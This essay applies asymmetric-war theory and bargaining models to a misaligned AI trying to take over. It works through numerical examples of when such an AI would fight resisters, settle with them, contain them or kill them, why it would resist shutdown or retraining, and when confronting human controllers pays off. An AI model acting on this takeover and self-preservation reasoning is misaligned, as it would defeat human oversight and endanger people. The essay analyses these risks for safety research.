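# What could play the part of political will in a misaligned AI adversary

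## What political will does in a war, and what an AI lacks

Political will, in the study of war, is a side's readiness to keep bearing the losses and expense of a conflict that it could continue. It matters most when one side is far stronger than the other. The weaker side usually cannot destroy the stronger side's army or invade its territory. But it can sometimes make the war so long and expensive that the stronger side gives up with most of its forces intact, as France did in Algeria and the United States did in Vietnam.

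The same idea now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could turn against the people who built it and seize control. One common response is that people have beaten technologically superior enemies before, by outlasting them. This response depends on the AI having something like political will that people could wear down. To judge whether it would, we need to know how political will wears down in humans.

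### How the stronger side loses

The classic account is Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), which starts from a puzzle about colonial history. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still lost, so a shortage of force could not explain the defeat.

Mack looked instead at what each side stood to lose. The Vietnamese could not invade France or, later, the United States, so the stronger country's survival was never in question, while the Vietnamese were already under occupation. Mack called the war "total" for the weak side and "limited" for the strong one.

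A government in a total war puts the war ahead of everything else. In a limited war, the people who want to fight have to compete for money, men and attention with people who want other things. By Mack's figures, the American force in Vietnam at its peak was less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. Washington had the material means to send more, but political obstacles prevented it, and these grew as the war went on.

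Mack's distinction between direct and indirect costs is the part of his argument that matters most for the AI case. Direct costs are dead soldiers and wrecked equipment. A rich country can replace the equipment and recruit more soldiers, so these losses don't defeat it. They matter strategically only when they lead to indirect costs, such as resentment of taxes and the draft, collapsing morale among the troops, and splits inside the government. The quarrel over the war then becomes a further cost, because it gets in the way of everything else the government is trying to do. Mack thought that leaders in this position concede because the balance of political forces at home has shifted against them, not because they have a change of heart.

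Algeria is a good example. When the revolt began in 1954, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that the only negotiation was war. France eventually deployed 400,000 men. Its army destroyed the network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, in the city of Algiers, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. Yet by 1962 France had granted all of the rebels' original demands, with the support of most French voters. Mack attributed this mainly to the war's burden on the French themselves, although the army's use of torture in Algiers also provoked opposition. France could also withdraw safely, because the FLN had never been able to threaten France itself.

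Mack's account does not explain why strong states win some of these wars. Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, argued that the result depends on what the strong state is trying to get. It can achieve some aims, such as seizing territory, by brute force, and military strength largely decides those wars. Other aims require the target to keep complying. The outcome then depends more on resolve, meaning how much each side will put up with, which is hard to measure before the fighting starts. Strong states therefore tend to underestimate what it will take to win wars over compliance, and they withdraw once they expect victory to take more than they are willing to bear.

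The Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* reports that major powers' interventions with brute-force aims last an average of 15 months and succeed 75% of the time. Interventions that depend on the target's compliance last an average of 36 months and achieve their main political objective less than half the time. The gap is large, but it is a correlation across wars that governments chose to enter, and compliance wars may differ in other ways too.

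In Mack's theory, the strong state fails because its will erodes during the war. In Sullivan's, its will can hold steady, but it discovers that it misjudged what winning would take. An AI that was very good at forecasting would presumably make that mistake less often, and would start only the fights it was prepared to finish. Sullivan's distinction between brute-force and compliance aims could also apply to an AI. If it only needs people out of the way, it has a brute-force aim. If it needs them to keep working, it has a compliance aim, and stubborn people are in a much better position.

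Arreguin-Toft (2001) offers a rival explanation, that strong sides lose because they choose the wrong strategy for their opponent. Political will still matters under this explanation, because a guerrilla strategy can prolong a war, but prolonging it leads to victory only if the stronger side eventually stops fighting.

### Misaligned AI and takeover

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This process can produce a misaligned AI, which is a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system has a goal in this sense if it reliably picks actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

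A takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse. It could happen through open violence or through the gradual capture of companies, armies and infrastructure. Political will becomes relevant once some people, here called resisters, fight back, either during the attempt or after it has succeeded.

An AI model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is an instance, and destroying an instance does not harm the model as long as the weights survive elsewhere. Instances need machines to run on. The firm or government that runs an AI system, and supplies its computers, power and legal cover, is its host. A takeover attempt could well begin on the host's own computers without the host knowing.

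### The argument from guerrilla wars

The sceptic argues that superior technology has repeatedly failed to subdue determined people, and that a hostile AI's main advantage would be superior technology or the intelligence to invent it. The sceptic concludes that we shouldn't expect such an AI to be able to subdue humanity.

The clearest version of this argument about superintelligence itself (an AI far more capable than any human) is in Maciej Cegłowski's conference talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). His "Argument From Emus" recalls how Australia sent soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns to kill emus in the 1930s, to help struggling farmers. The birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and disappeared into the landscape, and the army went home humiliated. Cegłowski tells the story as a joke, but he is serious about its point that a large advantage in intelligence and weapons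 was not enough to defeat much less intelligent creatures.

Most writers who bring up Vietnam when discussing AI are thinking of AI that humans control. The Libertarian Institute's *The Sapper in the Sewer* imagines governments sending AI-guided killing machines against people, and predicts that technologically inferior humans will resist and perhaps overcome them, as they did in Vietnam. John Feffer, writing for Common Dreams, makes a similar case about AI-assisted war against Iran, citing the Taliban and others who outlasted better-armed American forces. An opinion piece in The Hill warns against treating AI as a silver bullet, noting that helicopters saved many wounded soldiers in Vietnam but did not change the war's outcome, because the other side was willing to absorb its losses.

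These arguments are reasonable when applied to a government that buys AI weapons. Such a government still answers to voters, or at least to its own elite, and still has other things to spend money on. Mack's mechanism can therefore work on it, though perhaps more slowly if it loses machines instead of soldiers. None of this automatically applies to an AI fighting for its own goals.

Other sceptics doubt that the AI would ever gain the stronger position. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* argues that takeover stories treat intelligence as power, when someone has to painstakingly convert it into power in an unforgiving world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would wipe humanity out. Reason's review of the book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, similarly argues that they confuse understanding the world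 with being able to act on it.

If this objection about capability is right, people can win by ordinary means and nobody needs to ask about the AI's will. But not every critic of the book accepts it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, also a critical review, grants that a superintelligence "could probably kill us". One reviewer's judgement doesn't prove this, but the guerrilla analogy was meant to help when the AI is strong enough to win battles. It therefore makes sense to test the analogy by assuming that the AI is that strong.

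### What the AI lacks

Mack's argument is hard to apply to an AI because it depends on direct costs leading to indirect ones. When a soldier dies, grieving families, frightened conscripts, newspapers and eventually voters put pressure on the government. When resisters destroy a robot or a data centre, the AI has no electorate to punish it and no conscripts to desert, and another copy can take over from a lost instance. The loss may still matter to the AI, but it remains a direct cost, and Mack argued that direct costs alone do not make strong sides quit.

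The emus benefited from fighting an opponent that answered to a public. They "won" only by embarrassing people who had more important priorities and were in no danger from them.

The stakes may also be different. People who defeated an AI's takeover attempt would very likely shut it down or retrain it. Either would stop it from pursuing its goals, so it would have a strong reason to avoid losing even if it didn't care about its own survival. It might have no safe way to back out, whereas the French army could leave. An AI in this position would be fighting a total war in Mack's sense, so its opponents would lack the asymmetry that favoured the Vietnamese and the Algerians.

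Mack described human opponents of this kind. European settlers in Algeria and Rhodesia had everything at stake, and he expected settlers who broke with the mother country to be in many ways a more formidable enemy than the mother country, despite being far weaker, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. Such regimes never questioned whether to fight the insurgents, only how. He thought moral restraint also weakened when the stakes were this high. He wrote that the firebombing of Dresden caused no moral outrage in wartime Britain, while the bombing of civilian areas in Vietnam caused a great deal in America, and he attributed the difference to what each public believed was at stake.

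The resisters would be fighting for survival too, so the better comparison may be the Second World War. Both sides in that war fought with little restraint, and conventional strength mattered a great deal.

How far the reversal goes depends on timing. During a takeover attempt, people can still shut the AI down. Once the AI has secured control, a few surviving bands of resisters might pose no threat to it, and the war would again be limited from its side. Fighting them would then compete with the AI's other goals. This is closer to the situation Mack described, except that there would be no domestic politics to turn the competition into a withdrawal. The resisters would also have to survive long enough for the costs of fighting them to build up. Mack noted that the Soviet Union faced no such attrition in Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it crushed resistance before that could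 happen.

All of these comparisons call for caution. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, by the military scholar Ben Zweibelson, suggests that technology acting on its own motives, rather than as a human tool, could be the final change in warfare from a human point of view. If human ideas of war don't fit such an opponent, that weakens the guerrilla analogy and, equally, any claim to know that an AI would fight to the end.

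### What might do the same job

An AI without voters might still be worn down. Mack rejected the view that only democracies lose this way. Portugal's dictatorship tolerated no popular opposition to its wars in Africa, but its ruling elite still split over whether the colonies were worth fighting for, with younger technocrats preferring closer ties to Europe. Portugal also relied on its NATO allies for arms. The United States pressed the Netherlands to settle with the Indonesian nationalists by threatening to cut off its Marshall Plan aid. Mack thought that internal divisions were built into limited wars, but that outside pressure depended on the circumstances of the time and couldn't be explained by a general theory.

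So the thing to look for is anything in an AI's situation that could turn its losses into a reason to stop. If resisters can act on it, it gives them leverage, which is the ability to change what the AI does by imposing a cost or withholding something it needs. There are five main candidates:

- Fighting uses up computers, energy and time that the AI could have put towards its other goals.
- The AI might grow weary of a long conflict, or have scruples about the harm it is doing.
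- It might be risk-averse, valuing a gamble over resources at less than its average payoff, and so prefer a smaller but certain share to a chance of taking everything.
- Several AI systems might be involved, and they might disagree about whether to carry on.
- In the early stages the AI might depend on human firms and governments, which could stop supplying what it needs.

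## When an adversary stops fighting

To work, each of the five candidates would have to make the AI expect a better outcome from stopping than from fighting on. Writing out that comparison shows which part of the AI's calculation a candidate could change and how large the change would have to be.

### The stopping condition

Suppose an AI is partway through a conflict with resisters. It can fight on, or it can accept a settlement, which here means any arrangement under which the AI stops fighting and keeps or receives something. Its choice depends on five quantities:

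- V, the value to the AI of winning outright, measured by how far winning advances its goals
- p, its chance of winning
- c, the cost it would still have to pay to finish the war
- S, the value of the settlement
- q, the chance that the other side honours the settlement

Assume that the AI gets nothing if it loses, and nothing if it stops and the other side then breaks the settlement. Fighting on is worth pV − c on average, and stopping is worth qS. So the AI fights on while

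pV − c > qS.

In this example, V = 100, p = 0.9, c = 20, S = 60 and q = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. Fighting on is worth 90 − 20 = 70 and stopping is worth 30, so the AI fights. The table shows what happens when some of the numbers change.

| Case | Fighting on (pV − c) | Stopping (qS) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 70 | 30 | The AI fights |
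| Remaining cost rises to 70 | 20 | 30 | The AI stops |
| Cost is 70, but q falls to 0.2 | 20 | 12 | The AI fights |
| Cost is 70 and q is 0.5, but V and S are ten times larger | 830 | 300 | The AI fights |

If the resisters raise only the AI's remaining cost, the AI may prefer to stop even though it is as likely to win as before. This is the result people hope for from guerrilla war. With the starting values, the remaining cost has to exceed 60 for this to happen.

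If the AI then comes to doubt that people will keep their word, the same damage achieves nothing. It also achieves nothing if the stakes are ten times larger, because the resisters would then need to inflict damage of more than 600. An AI that wanted to turn every available resource into something it valued might have stakes this large, and losses that would bring down a government could be trivial to it.

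Resisters could also try to lower p, but with the starting values they would have to push it below 0.5. That would be ordinary military success, and people who can achieve it don't need the AI to lose its will.

Human politics mostly affects V and c. In Mack's limited wars, V is small for the stronger side, and indirect losses make c much larger than the material losses alone. For an AI fighting a total war, V is large and c may be little more than the material losses.

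Using the average, pV, assumes that the AI is risk-neutral. A risk-averse AI would settle sooner.

### Only future costs count

The cost c leaves out everything the AI has already spent. Stopping can't recover those losses, so they are no reason to stop. This makes exhaustion harder to produce than it looks.

Suppose the AI correctly expects to lose 50 over the whole war, with the other starting values unchanged. Fighting is worth 40 and settling is worth 30, so it begins. Halfway through, it has lost 25 and expects to lose 25 more. Fighting on is now worth 65. The AI has a stronger reason to continue than it had on the first day, because only half of the losses needed for victory are still ahead. If it had expected to lose 70 over the whole war, it would not have started.

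So losses that the AI foresees either deter it at the start or don't stop it at all. Losses can wear it down later only if something turns out worse than it expected. For example, it might expect to lose 20 in total, lose that much, and then discover that victory will take another 65. Fighting on is now worth only 25, so it settles for 30. Strong states fail this way in Sullivan's account.

Even a very good forecaster could end up in this position through bad luck. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that its losses from the war will be 20 and a 30% chance that they will be 80, and it expects to find out early which is true. It could reasonably attack, planning to settle if it learns that its losses would be 80. That plan is worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, well above the 30 it would get by settling immediately.

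But the plan depends on the settlement still being available after the attack. If the attack makes people so hostile that q drops to 0.1, the settlement is worth only 6. Fighting the expensive war is worth 10, so the AI fights that war to the end too.

If resisters reveal an ability to do damage, it can deter the AI, but the AI can also prepare for it. A hidden ability can't deter the AI, although it might later surprise the AI and make it stop.

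### Three tests for each candidate

The stopping condition suggests three tests for anything that might play the part of political will:

- **Can resisters move the term?** An AI might have a weakness that nobody outside it can affect.
- **Is the change large relative to the AI's stake?** A cost of 70 was enough when victory was worth 100 and far too little when it was worth 1,000.
- **Is conceding better for the AI than waiting, containing the resisters or killing them?** An AI that stops attacking hasn't necessarily given anything up.

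The last test is needed because the stopping condition compares only two options. A real AI might also pause while it builds more machines, fence the resisters into places it doesn't need, or decide that killing them all would take fewer resources than fighting them for years. If the best of these alternatives is worth W to the AI, it concedes only when qS exceeds both pV − c and W. In the case where the AI stops, the settlement is worth 30. If the AI could expect 50 from waiting behind a defended perimeter, it would do that instead, and the resisters would get a ceasefire but no concession.

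Resisters who do more damage can also make this problem worse, because the AI then gains more by getting rid of them.

### Why both sides may fight when a deal would suit them better

The stopping condition describes only the AI's side of the choice. The people on the other side also have to offer a settlement and keep to it. Political scientists often study this with a bargaining model that James Fearon set out in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the model to conflict between people and AI systems in his 2025 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

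The model starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two sides are dividing a pot of resources worth 100. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of the pot and the winner takes the rest. With even odds of winning, each side can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width always equals the amount war would destroy.

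A deal can be better than war for both sides even if one is much stronger. If an AI has a 90% chance of winning the same war, it can expect 72 from fighting and people can expect 8. Both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 72 and 92. So an AI's superior strength isn't enough to explain a war, though it does mean that people will get the smaller share.

A bargain also has to be believable. In the starting case of the stopping condition, fighting was worth 70 to the AI, so a settlement worth 71 would stop it if people were certain to keep their word. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, even a promise of the full 100 is worth just 50, and no offer can stop the AI. A promise of 100 would work only if people were more than 70% likely to keep it.

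Goldstein argues that three causes of war would be especially likely between people and AI systems: information failures, shifts in power and missing focal points.

Information failures can prevent a settlement, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90%, it wants at least 72 to settle. If people put their own chance at 50%, they want at least 40. Those demands add up to 112, so no division of the 100 satisfies both sides.

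Goldstein thinks people would struggle to estimate an AI's chances of winning a war. Developers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, but nobody has a good way to convert a test score into a chance of winning. There has been no war against an AI to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect the AI, and people might be unable to read its plans from its internal workings.

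Shared uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal, because two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement about them. The AI and its opponents might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each side would have a reason to bluff. People might also be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI as an obedient tool.

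People would make many of these errors, but resisters can exhaust the AI only if the AI itself misjudges how much it would lose by fighting. If people overrate their chances, for example, they may refuse a deal and end up in a war even though the AI predicted its own losses correctly.

A side that is growing stronger may be unable to commit to keeping today's terms. Suppose there is a pot of 100 to divide this year and another next year. People have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance next year. A war destroys a fifth of that year's pot, and whoever wins a war this year also keeps all of next year's pot.

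If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × (80 + 100) = 144. If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on at least 72 next year, leaving people at most 28. Even if the AI gave them all 100 this year, they would end up with at most 128, so they attack.

Both sides would have done better if the AI could have made a binding promise. It could have offered people everything this year and 60 next year, for a total of 160. The AI would have kept 40, more than the 36 it can expect from the war.

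Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of striking before a rival grows stronger. He expects AI capabilities to keep rising as developers use more data and computing power. The rise could be sudden if new abilities appear without warning or if AI systems speed up AI research. Sudden changes are more dangerous because gradual ones may leave time to adjust the bargain.

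Some bargains would also change the balance of power by themselves. An AI that agreed to a reliable off-switch would be weaker in any later dispute, as would people who agreed to let the AI improve itself. It is hard to compromise over terms like these. Goldstein compares them with Fearon's example of the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage.

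**Missing focal points.** The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They matter because restraint only makes sense if the other side is restrained too. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.

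Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to protect. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly to save its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities, where people couldn't attack them without killing their neighbours. Goldstein suggests substitutes, such as a published list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or a physical territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica.

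Without clear limits, a conflict with an AI could become a total war before anyone had a chance to grow tired of it.

Goldstein restricts his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models are of little use for dramatically stronger systems, just as they are for people stepping on anthills. For example, if an AI is 99% certain to win a war that would destroy only 1% of what the two sides are fighting over, it won't accept less than about 98%. A deal is still possible, but it would leave people with at most about 2%.

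### The exit problem

France could safely leave Algeria, but the people who control an AI's computers could still shut it down or retrain it after it stopped fighting. This is the exit problem, and it makes q low even when the people offering the settlement are sincere, because others may later break it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib point out that the law treats an AI system as its developer's property. The company can delete or retrain it at will, and usually has good reason to if the system is misaligned. An AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap. If the AI resisted, the government would probably side with the company. The AI would therefore have a reason to disable anyone who might help the company, which could mean most of humanity.

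They represent the resulting conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people would both be better off with mutual peace than with mutual attack, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, in some of which peace would be easier to reach.

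Threats to punish an AI for attacking don't help much if it already expects people to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose. People resisting the AI would have the same difficulty getting it to surrender, because a threat to destroy it is weak if it expects them to destroy it after it surrenders.

Promises are hard to believe too. As long as people keep a promise not to delete a misaligned AI, they give up computers they could use for a better system. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to break the promise early. A formal peace treaty wouldn't fix this. Salib and Goldstein note that if one side broke the treaty by destroying the other, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, and perhaps no court would be left to hear it.

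The exit problem is worst while people can still shut the AI down. After a secure takeover, the AI could safely stop fighting, but it would have much less reason to concede anything because it could keep everything it had taken. Resisters would have the best chance between these two situations, when the AI was protected enough to survive a settlement but still had something to gain from one. It's unclear whether such a period would occur or how long it would last.

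### Contracts and property as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They want to replace one enormous promise not to fight with a long series of small trades that a court can enforce.

An AI might, for instance, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. If either side cheated, the other could sue over that one deal. Each completed trade would leave both sides better off, and a side that attacked would lose the benefit of future trades.

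In their model, each successful trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. After 1,667 trades, peace has been worth 5,001, more than the attack. The rights would also give the AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties would help deter it.

This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties cared less about later trades, they would generally just need more of them, but that isn't always enough. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300, far less than the 5,000 from attacking. The trades would have to be much larger, or the AI extremely patient, for the proposal to work with these payoffs.

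Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to trust the other. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and it gets nothing if it chooses trade and people attack. Given the game's other payoffs, the AI does better by trading only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible, but hope that granting the rights would itself signal that people intended to cooperate. The signal would probably be more convincing before a conflict than during one.

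The proposal acknowledges that very powerful AI systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. Trade gives such systems no reason for peace.

It is less obvious how soon an AI would reach that point. An AI could be better than people at every task and still gain from hiring them. A lawyer who prepares tax returns faster than her accountant may still pay the accountant, because she earns more doing legal work in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it valued more.

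But the AI's incentives depend on which resource it is short of. People need energy to live, but they don't need AI chips. If energy were scarce, supporting human workers would use up what the AI wanted, and Salib and Goldstein expect it would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve.

### How much leverage a good bargain needs

An AI might make peace with people on terms that left them much worse off than they are today. In a 2026 preprint, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni worked out when people could avoid this. The standard is whether people end up better off than they were before AI existed.

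In the part of the model that matters here, the AI doesn't care about people at all. It shares resources with them only if it gets something in return or avoids a loss. Two quantities determine how much it would be willing to share:

- Independence, written θ, is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. At 0 it depends on people completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
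- Imposed cost, written γ, is the output that people could destroy if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources.

Suppose the AI's full output is 1. If bargaining fails, it produces θ without people and loses γ to the damage they do, so it ends up with θ − γ. If it makes a deal that gives people a share x of all resources and keeps them working, it produces 1 − x. It prefers the deal when 1 − x exceeds θ − γ, or equivalently when x is less than 1 − θ + γ.

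That is the most the AI would give up to avoid a breakdown. People can be better off than before AI only if this amount is greater than the share they need to match their old standard of living:

1 − θ + γ > needed share.

The condition adds two kinds of leverage, what the AI would lose without human help (1 − θ) and what people could destroy (γ). The values below are again illustrative and assume that people need a share of 0.2.

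| Situation | θ | γ | 1 − θ + γ | More than 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI still needs a lot of human help | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| AI needs little human help | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| People can also do serious damage | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| AI becomes ten times more capable | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.115 | No |

In the last case, people can destroy as much as before, but the AI produces ten times as much, so the same damage is a tenth as large relative to its output. The stopping condition gave a similar result when the stakes rose tenfold and the cost stayed at 70.

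The tenfold fall in γ depends on the damage that people could do staying fixed. That damage might instead grow along with an AI's output if the output came to depend on a few enormous data centres. Mohseni gives reasons for assuming that more capable AI systems will become more independent and harder to hurt, but doesn't derive this from the model.

The share that people need could also fall. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, a needed share of 0.2 corresponds to AI making resources five times as productive in human hands. If it made them ten times as productive, people would need only 0.1, and the last case in the table would pass. This can't protect people indefinitely, because once the AI is fully independent, their only leverage is the damage they can do, and γ alone has to exceed the share they need.

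The model leaves out several of the difficulties already described. It treats all AI systems as one party and all people as another, although competing AI systems might offer people better terms and some groups of people would have far more leverage than others. It also assumes that both sides keep any agreement they reach, so q in the stopping condition is 1, which is optimistic given the exit problem.

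Even under these assumptions, passing the test only makes a good bargain possible. The deal must also leave people with enough to keep doing the work the AI relies on, and the outcome depends on each side's bargaining power. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would pay people only what it had to. That could leave them worse off than before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely.

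Mohseni tested how often this matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values, with γ set to zero. A good bargain with an uncaring AI was possible in 62.3% of them, but people got one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts.

An AI that fails the test might still make concessions rather than fight to the end. In the last case in the table, it would give up as much as 11.5% of all resources to avoid a breakdown. Resisters could win a real concession and still have less than they had before AI.

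The kind of leverage people have also matters. If the AI depends on their work, killing them would reduce its output. If their only leverage is the ability to do damage, the AI would be better off without them, as Mohseni points out. It would then have a reason to disarm or kill them once it could do so before they could act.

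## What fighting costs the AI's other goals

Any machines, computing and time that an AI uses to fight resisters are unavailable for its other goals. Governments in Mack's limited wars weighed this trade-off through politics, but an AI could weigh it just by working out what else those resources could achieve.

If an AI has 1,000 robots building solar farms and moves 50 of them to guard duty for a year, it gives up the solar farms those 50 would have built and everything those farms would have powered. How much that matters depends on what the AI wants the power for.

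### Goals with a limit and goals without one

A satiable goal is one that an AI can fully achieve with a limited amount of resources, so anything beyond that is spare. With an insatiable goal, more resources always achieve more. Proving one particular theorem is a satiable goal, while proving as many theorems as possible is insatiable.

Suppose an AI controls 100 units of resources and faces a war that would use up 20. If its goal is insatiable, it loses 20 units' worth of what it wants. If its goal needs only 60 units, the 80 left after the war are still enough to achieve it in full. Resisters would have to destroy more than 40 units to affect that goal.

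A satiable goal therefore makes an AI harder to wear down but easier to settle with. A settlement that left it 60 units would be worth as much to it as total victory. In the stopping condition, c is then zero and S equals V, so the AI fights on only while it thinks it is more likely to win (p) than people are to keep their word (q). Resisters facing such an AI would gain more from making their promises believable than from destroying another data centre.

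Resisters can always hurt an AI with an insatiable goal, but a settlement hurts it too. If it were sure to win a war that left it with 80 units, it would refuse a deal that left it with 60.

It's unclear which kind of goal a misaligned AI would have. Mohseni assumes its goals would be insatiable, because more resources help with almost any open-ended aim, but accepts that this assumption could be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that training would probably give an AI a jumble of wants, and that one open-ended want among them would be enough to make it always want more energy. Even an AI with one modest goal might spend its spare resources making sure nobody could ever undo what it had achieved.

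A modest goal wouldn't necessarily make an AI accept human oversight either. Mohseni extends the bargaining model to people who want both material comfort and the power to correct the AI. Correction could stop the AI from achieving even a small goal, so it has a reason to resist. The more reliably people would use that power, the more the AI would have to care about them to accept it. A satiable AI might agree to a deal that left it alone with its 60 units, but people might not be willing to offer one.

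### Growth makes it cheaper to wait

Suppose an AI's output doubles every year, and resisters impose a fixed burden on it equal to 1% of today's output. After seven years its output is 128 times as large, so the burden is only about 0.008% of output. For a government whose economy grew by 3% a year, a burden that started at 1% of output would still be about 0.8% after seven years.

However, resources are also most valuable at the start, because the AI can invest them. A unit invested today becomes 128 units in seven years, so diverting a unit to fighting today leaves the AI with 128 fewer units then. Diverting a unit later would sacrifice less growth, which gives the AI a reason to put off fighting.

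For example, suppose crushing the resistance would take 5 units of resources, whether the AI did it now or in seven years. If it waits, it has to contain the resisters with fences and patrols, and it spends resources on these at the start of each year. The table gives the total resources each plan takes, in year-seven units, including the growth that the AI gives up.

| Plan | Cost by year seven |
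|---|---|
| Crush the resistance now | 640 |
| Contain it for 0.1 units a year, then crush it | 30.4 |
| Contain it for 1 unit a year, then crush it | 259 |
| Contain it for 3 units a year, then crush it | 767 |

With output doubling every year, delaying the attack by a year halves the share of output it takes. Waiting therefore leaves the AI more for its other goals, as long as a year of containment takes less than half the resources needed to crush the resistance. If output grew by only 10% a year, a year's delay would save about 9%, and the AI would attack at once unless containment took very few resources.

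An AI that switched to containment would be waiting until it could suppress the resisters using a tiny fraction of its output. The resisters might mistake this for the beginning of victory, because the raids would stop and the AI's machines would pull back to a defended line.

Resisters could try to spoil this plan by attacking what the AI needs to grow, such as chip factories and power plants. Destroying one unit of these today leaves the AI with 128 fewer units in seven years, so early sabotage does far more harm than the same sabotage later. But sabotage also increases the resources needed to contain the resistance. If containing it for a year takes more than half the resources needed to crush it, the AI is better off attacking immediately. The AI would also have no reason to wait if the resistance was growing as fast as the AI's own economy.

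### Guarding people or killing them

An AI could guard the resisters indefinitely, kill them, or even kill everyone. If its output doubles every year, guarding takes half as large a share of output each year as it did the year before, so guarding people forever adds up to only two years' worth at today's share (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). Killing them saves resources only if it takes less than that. For an AI that wasn't growing, and that valued next year's output at 99% of this year's, the same guarding would add up to 100 years' worth. Fast growth therefore weakens one reason for killing people, which is to save the resources needed to guard them.

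But monitoring people can fail, and the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing them sounds much easier than building a system that could catch every human attempt to create a competing superintelligence, even while people were trying to subvert that system.

This danger could easily matter more than the resources spent on guards. Suppose guarding people uses 1 unit of resources a year and the AI's victory is worth 10,000. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that people will build a rival that takes everything, the AI's expected loss is 10 units a year. The more the AI has to lose, the more it would give up to remove even a small threat. But killing people would also deprive the AI of any work they were still doing for it.

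People disagree about how these trade-offs would turn out. One reader, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks how many more resources an AI would gain by killing humans, and puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how people could die as a side effect of industrial expansion. The AI's factories might boil the oceans, for instance, and the AI might not care enough about people to use resources to keep them alive.

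In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back before they died as a side effect of anything, unless the AI disempowered them almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He calls the subject highly speculative, and nobody has evidence that could settle it. If he is right, resistance would make the middle outcomes less likely, but it would still be unclear which extreme would follow.

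### How much an AI would pay to be free

The AI's choice also depends on how much it values the future. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, worked out when an AI would gain by breaking free of human control. In the model, the AI earns a reward r in every period it keeps running. While people control it, they shut it down permanently with probability s in each period. It can instead confront them at a one-off cost C, which ends the risk of shutdown.

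The discount factor d measures the AI's patience. A reward that arrives one period later is worth d times as much to it as the same reward now. If it cooperates, it can expect

r + d(1−s)r + d²(1−s)²r + … = r/(1−d(1−s)).

If it confronts people, it earns nothing in the first period and r in every later one. The gain from confronting them is therefore

−C + dr/(1−d) − r/(1−d(1−s)).

With d = 0.99 and s = 0.01, freedom is worth 99r and cooperation is worth 50.25r. The AI would gain by confronting people as long as the fight lost it less than about 48.75 periods of reward. With d = 0.9 and the same chance of shutdown, freedom is worth 9r and cooperation about 9.17r, so the AI would do worse by confronting people even if it lost nothing in the fight. The next table shows how the largest loss worth accepting changes with patience and the risk of shutdown.

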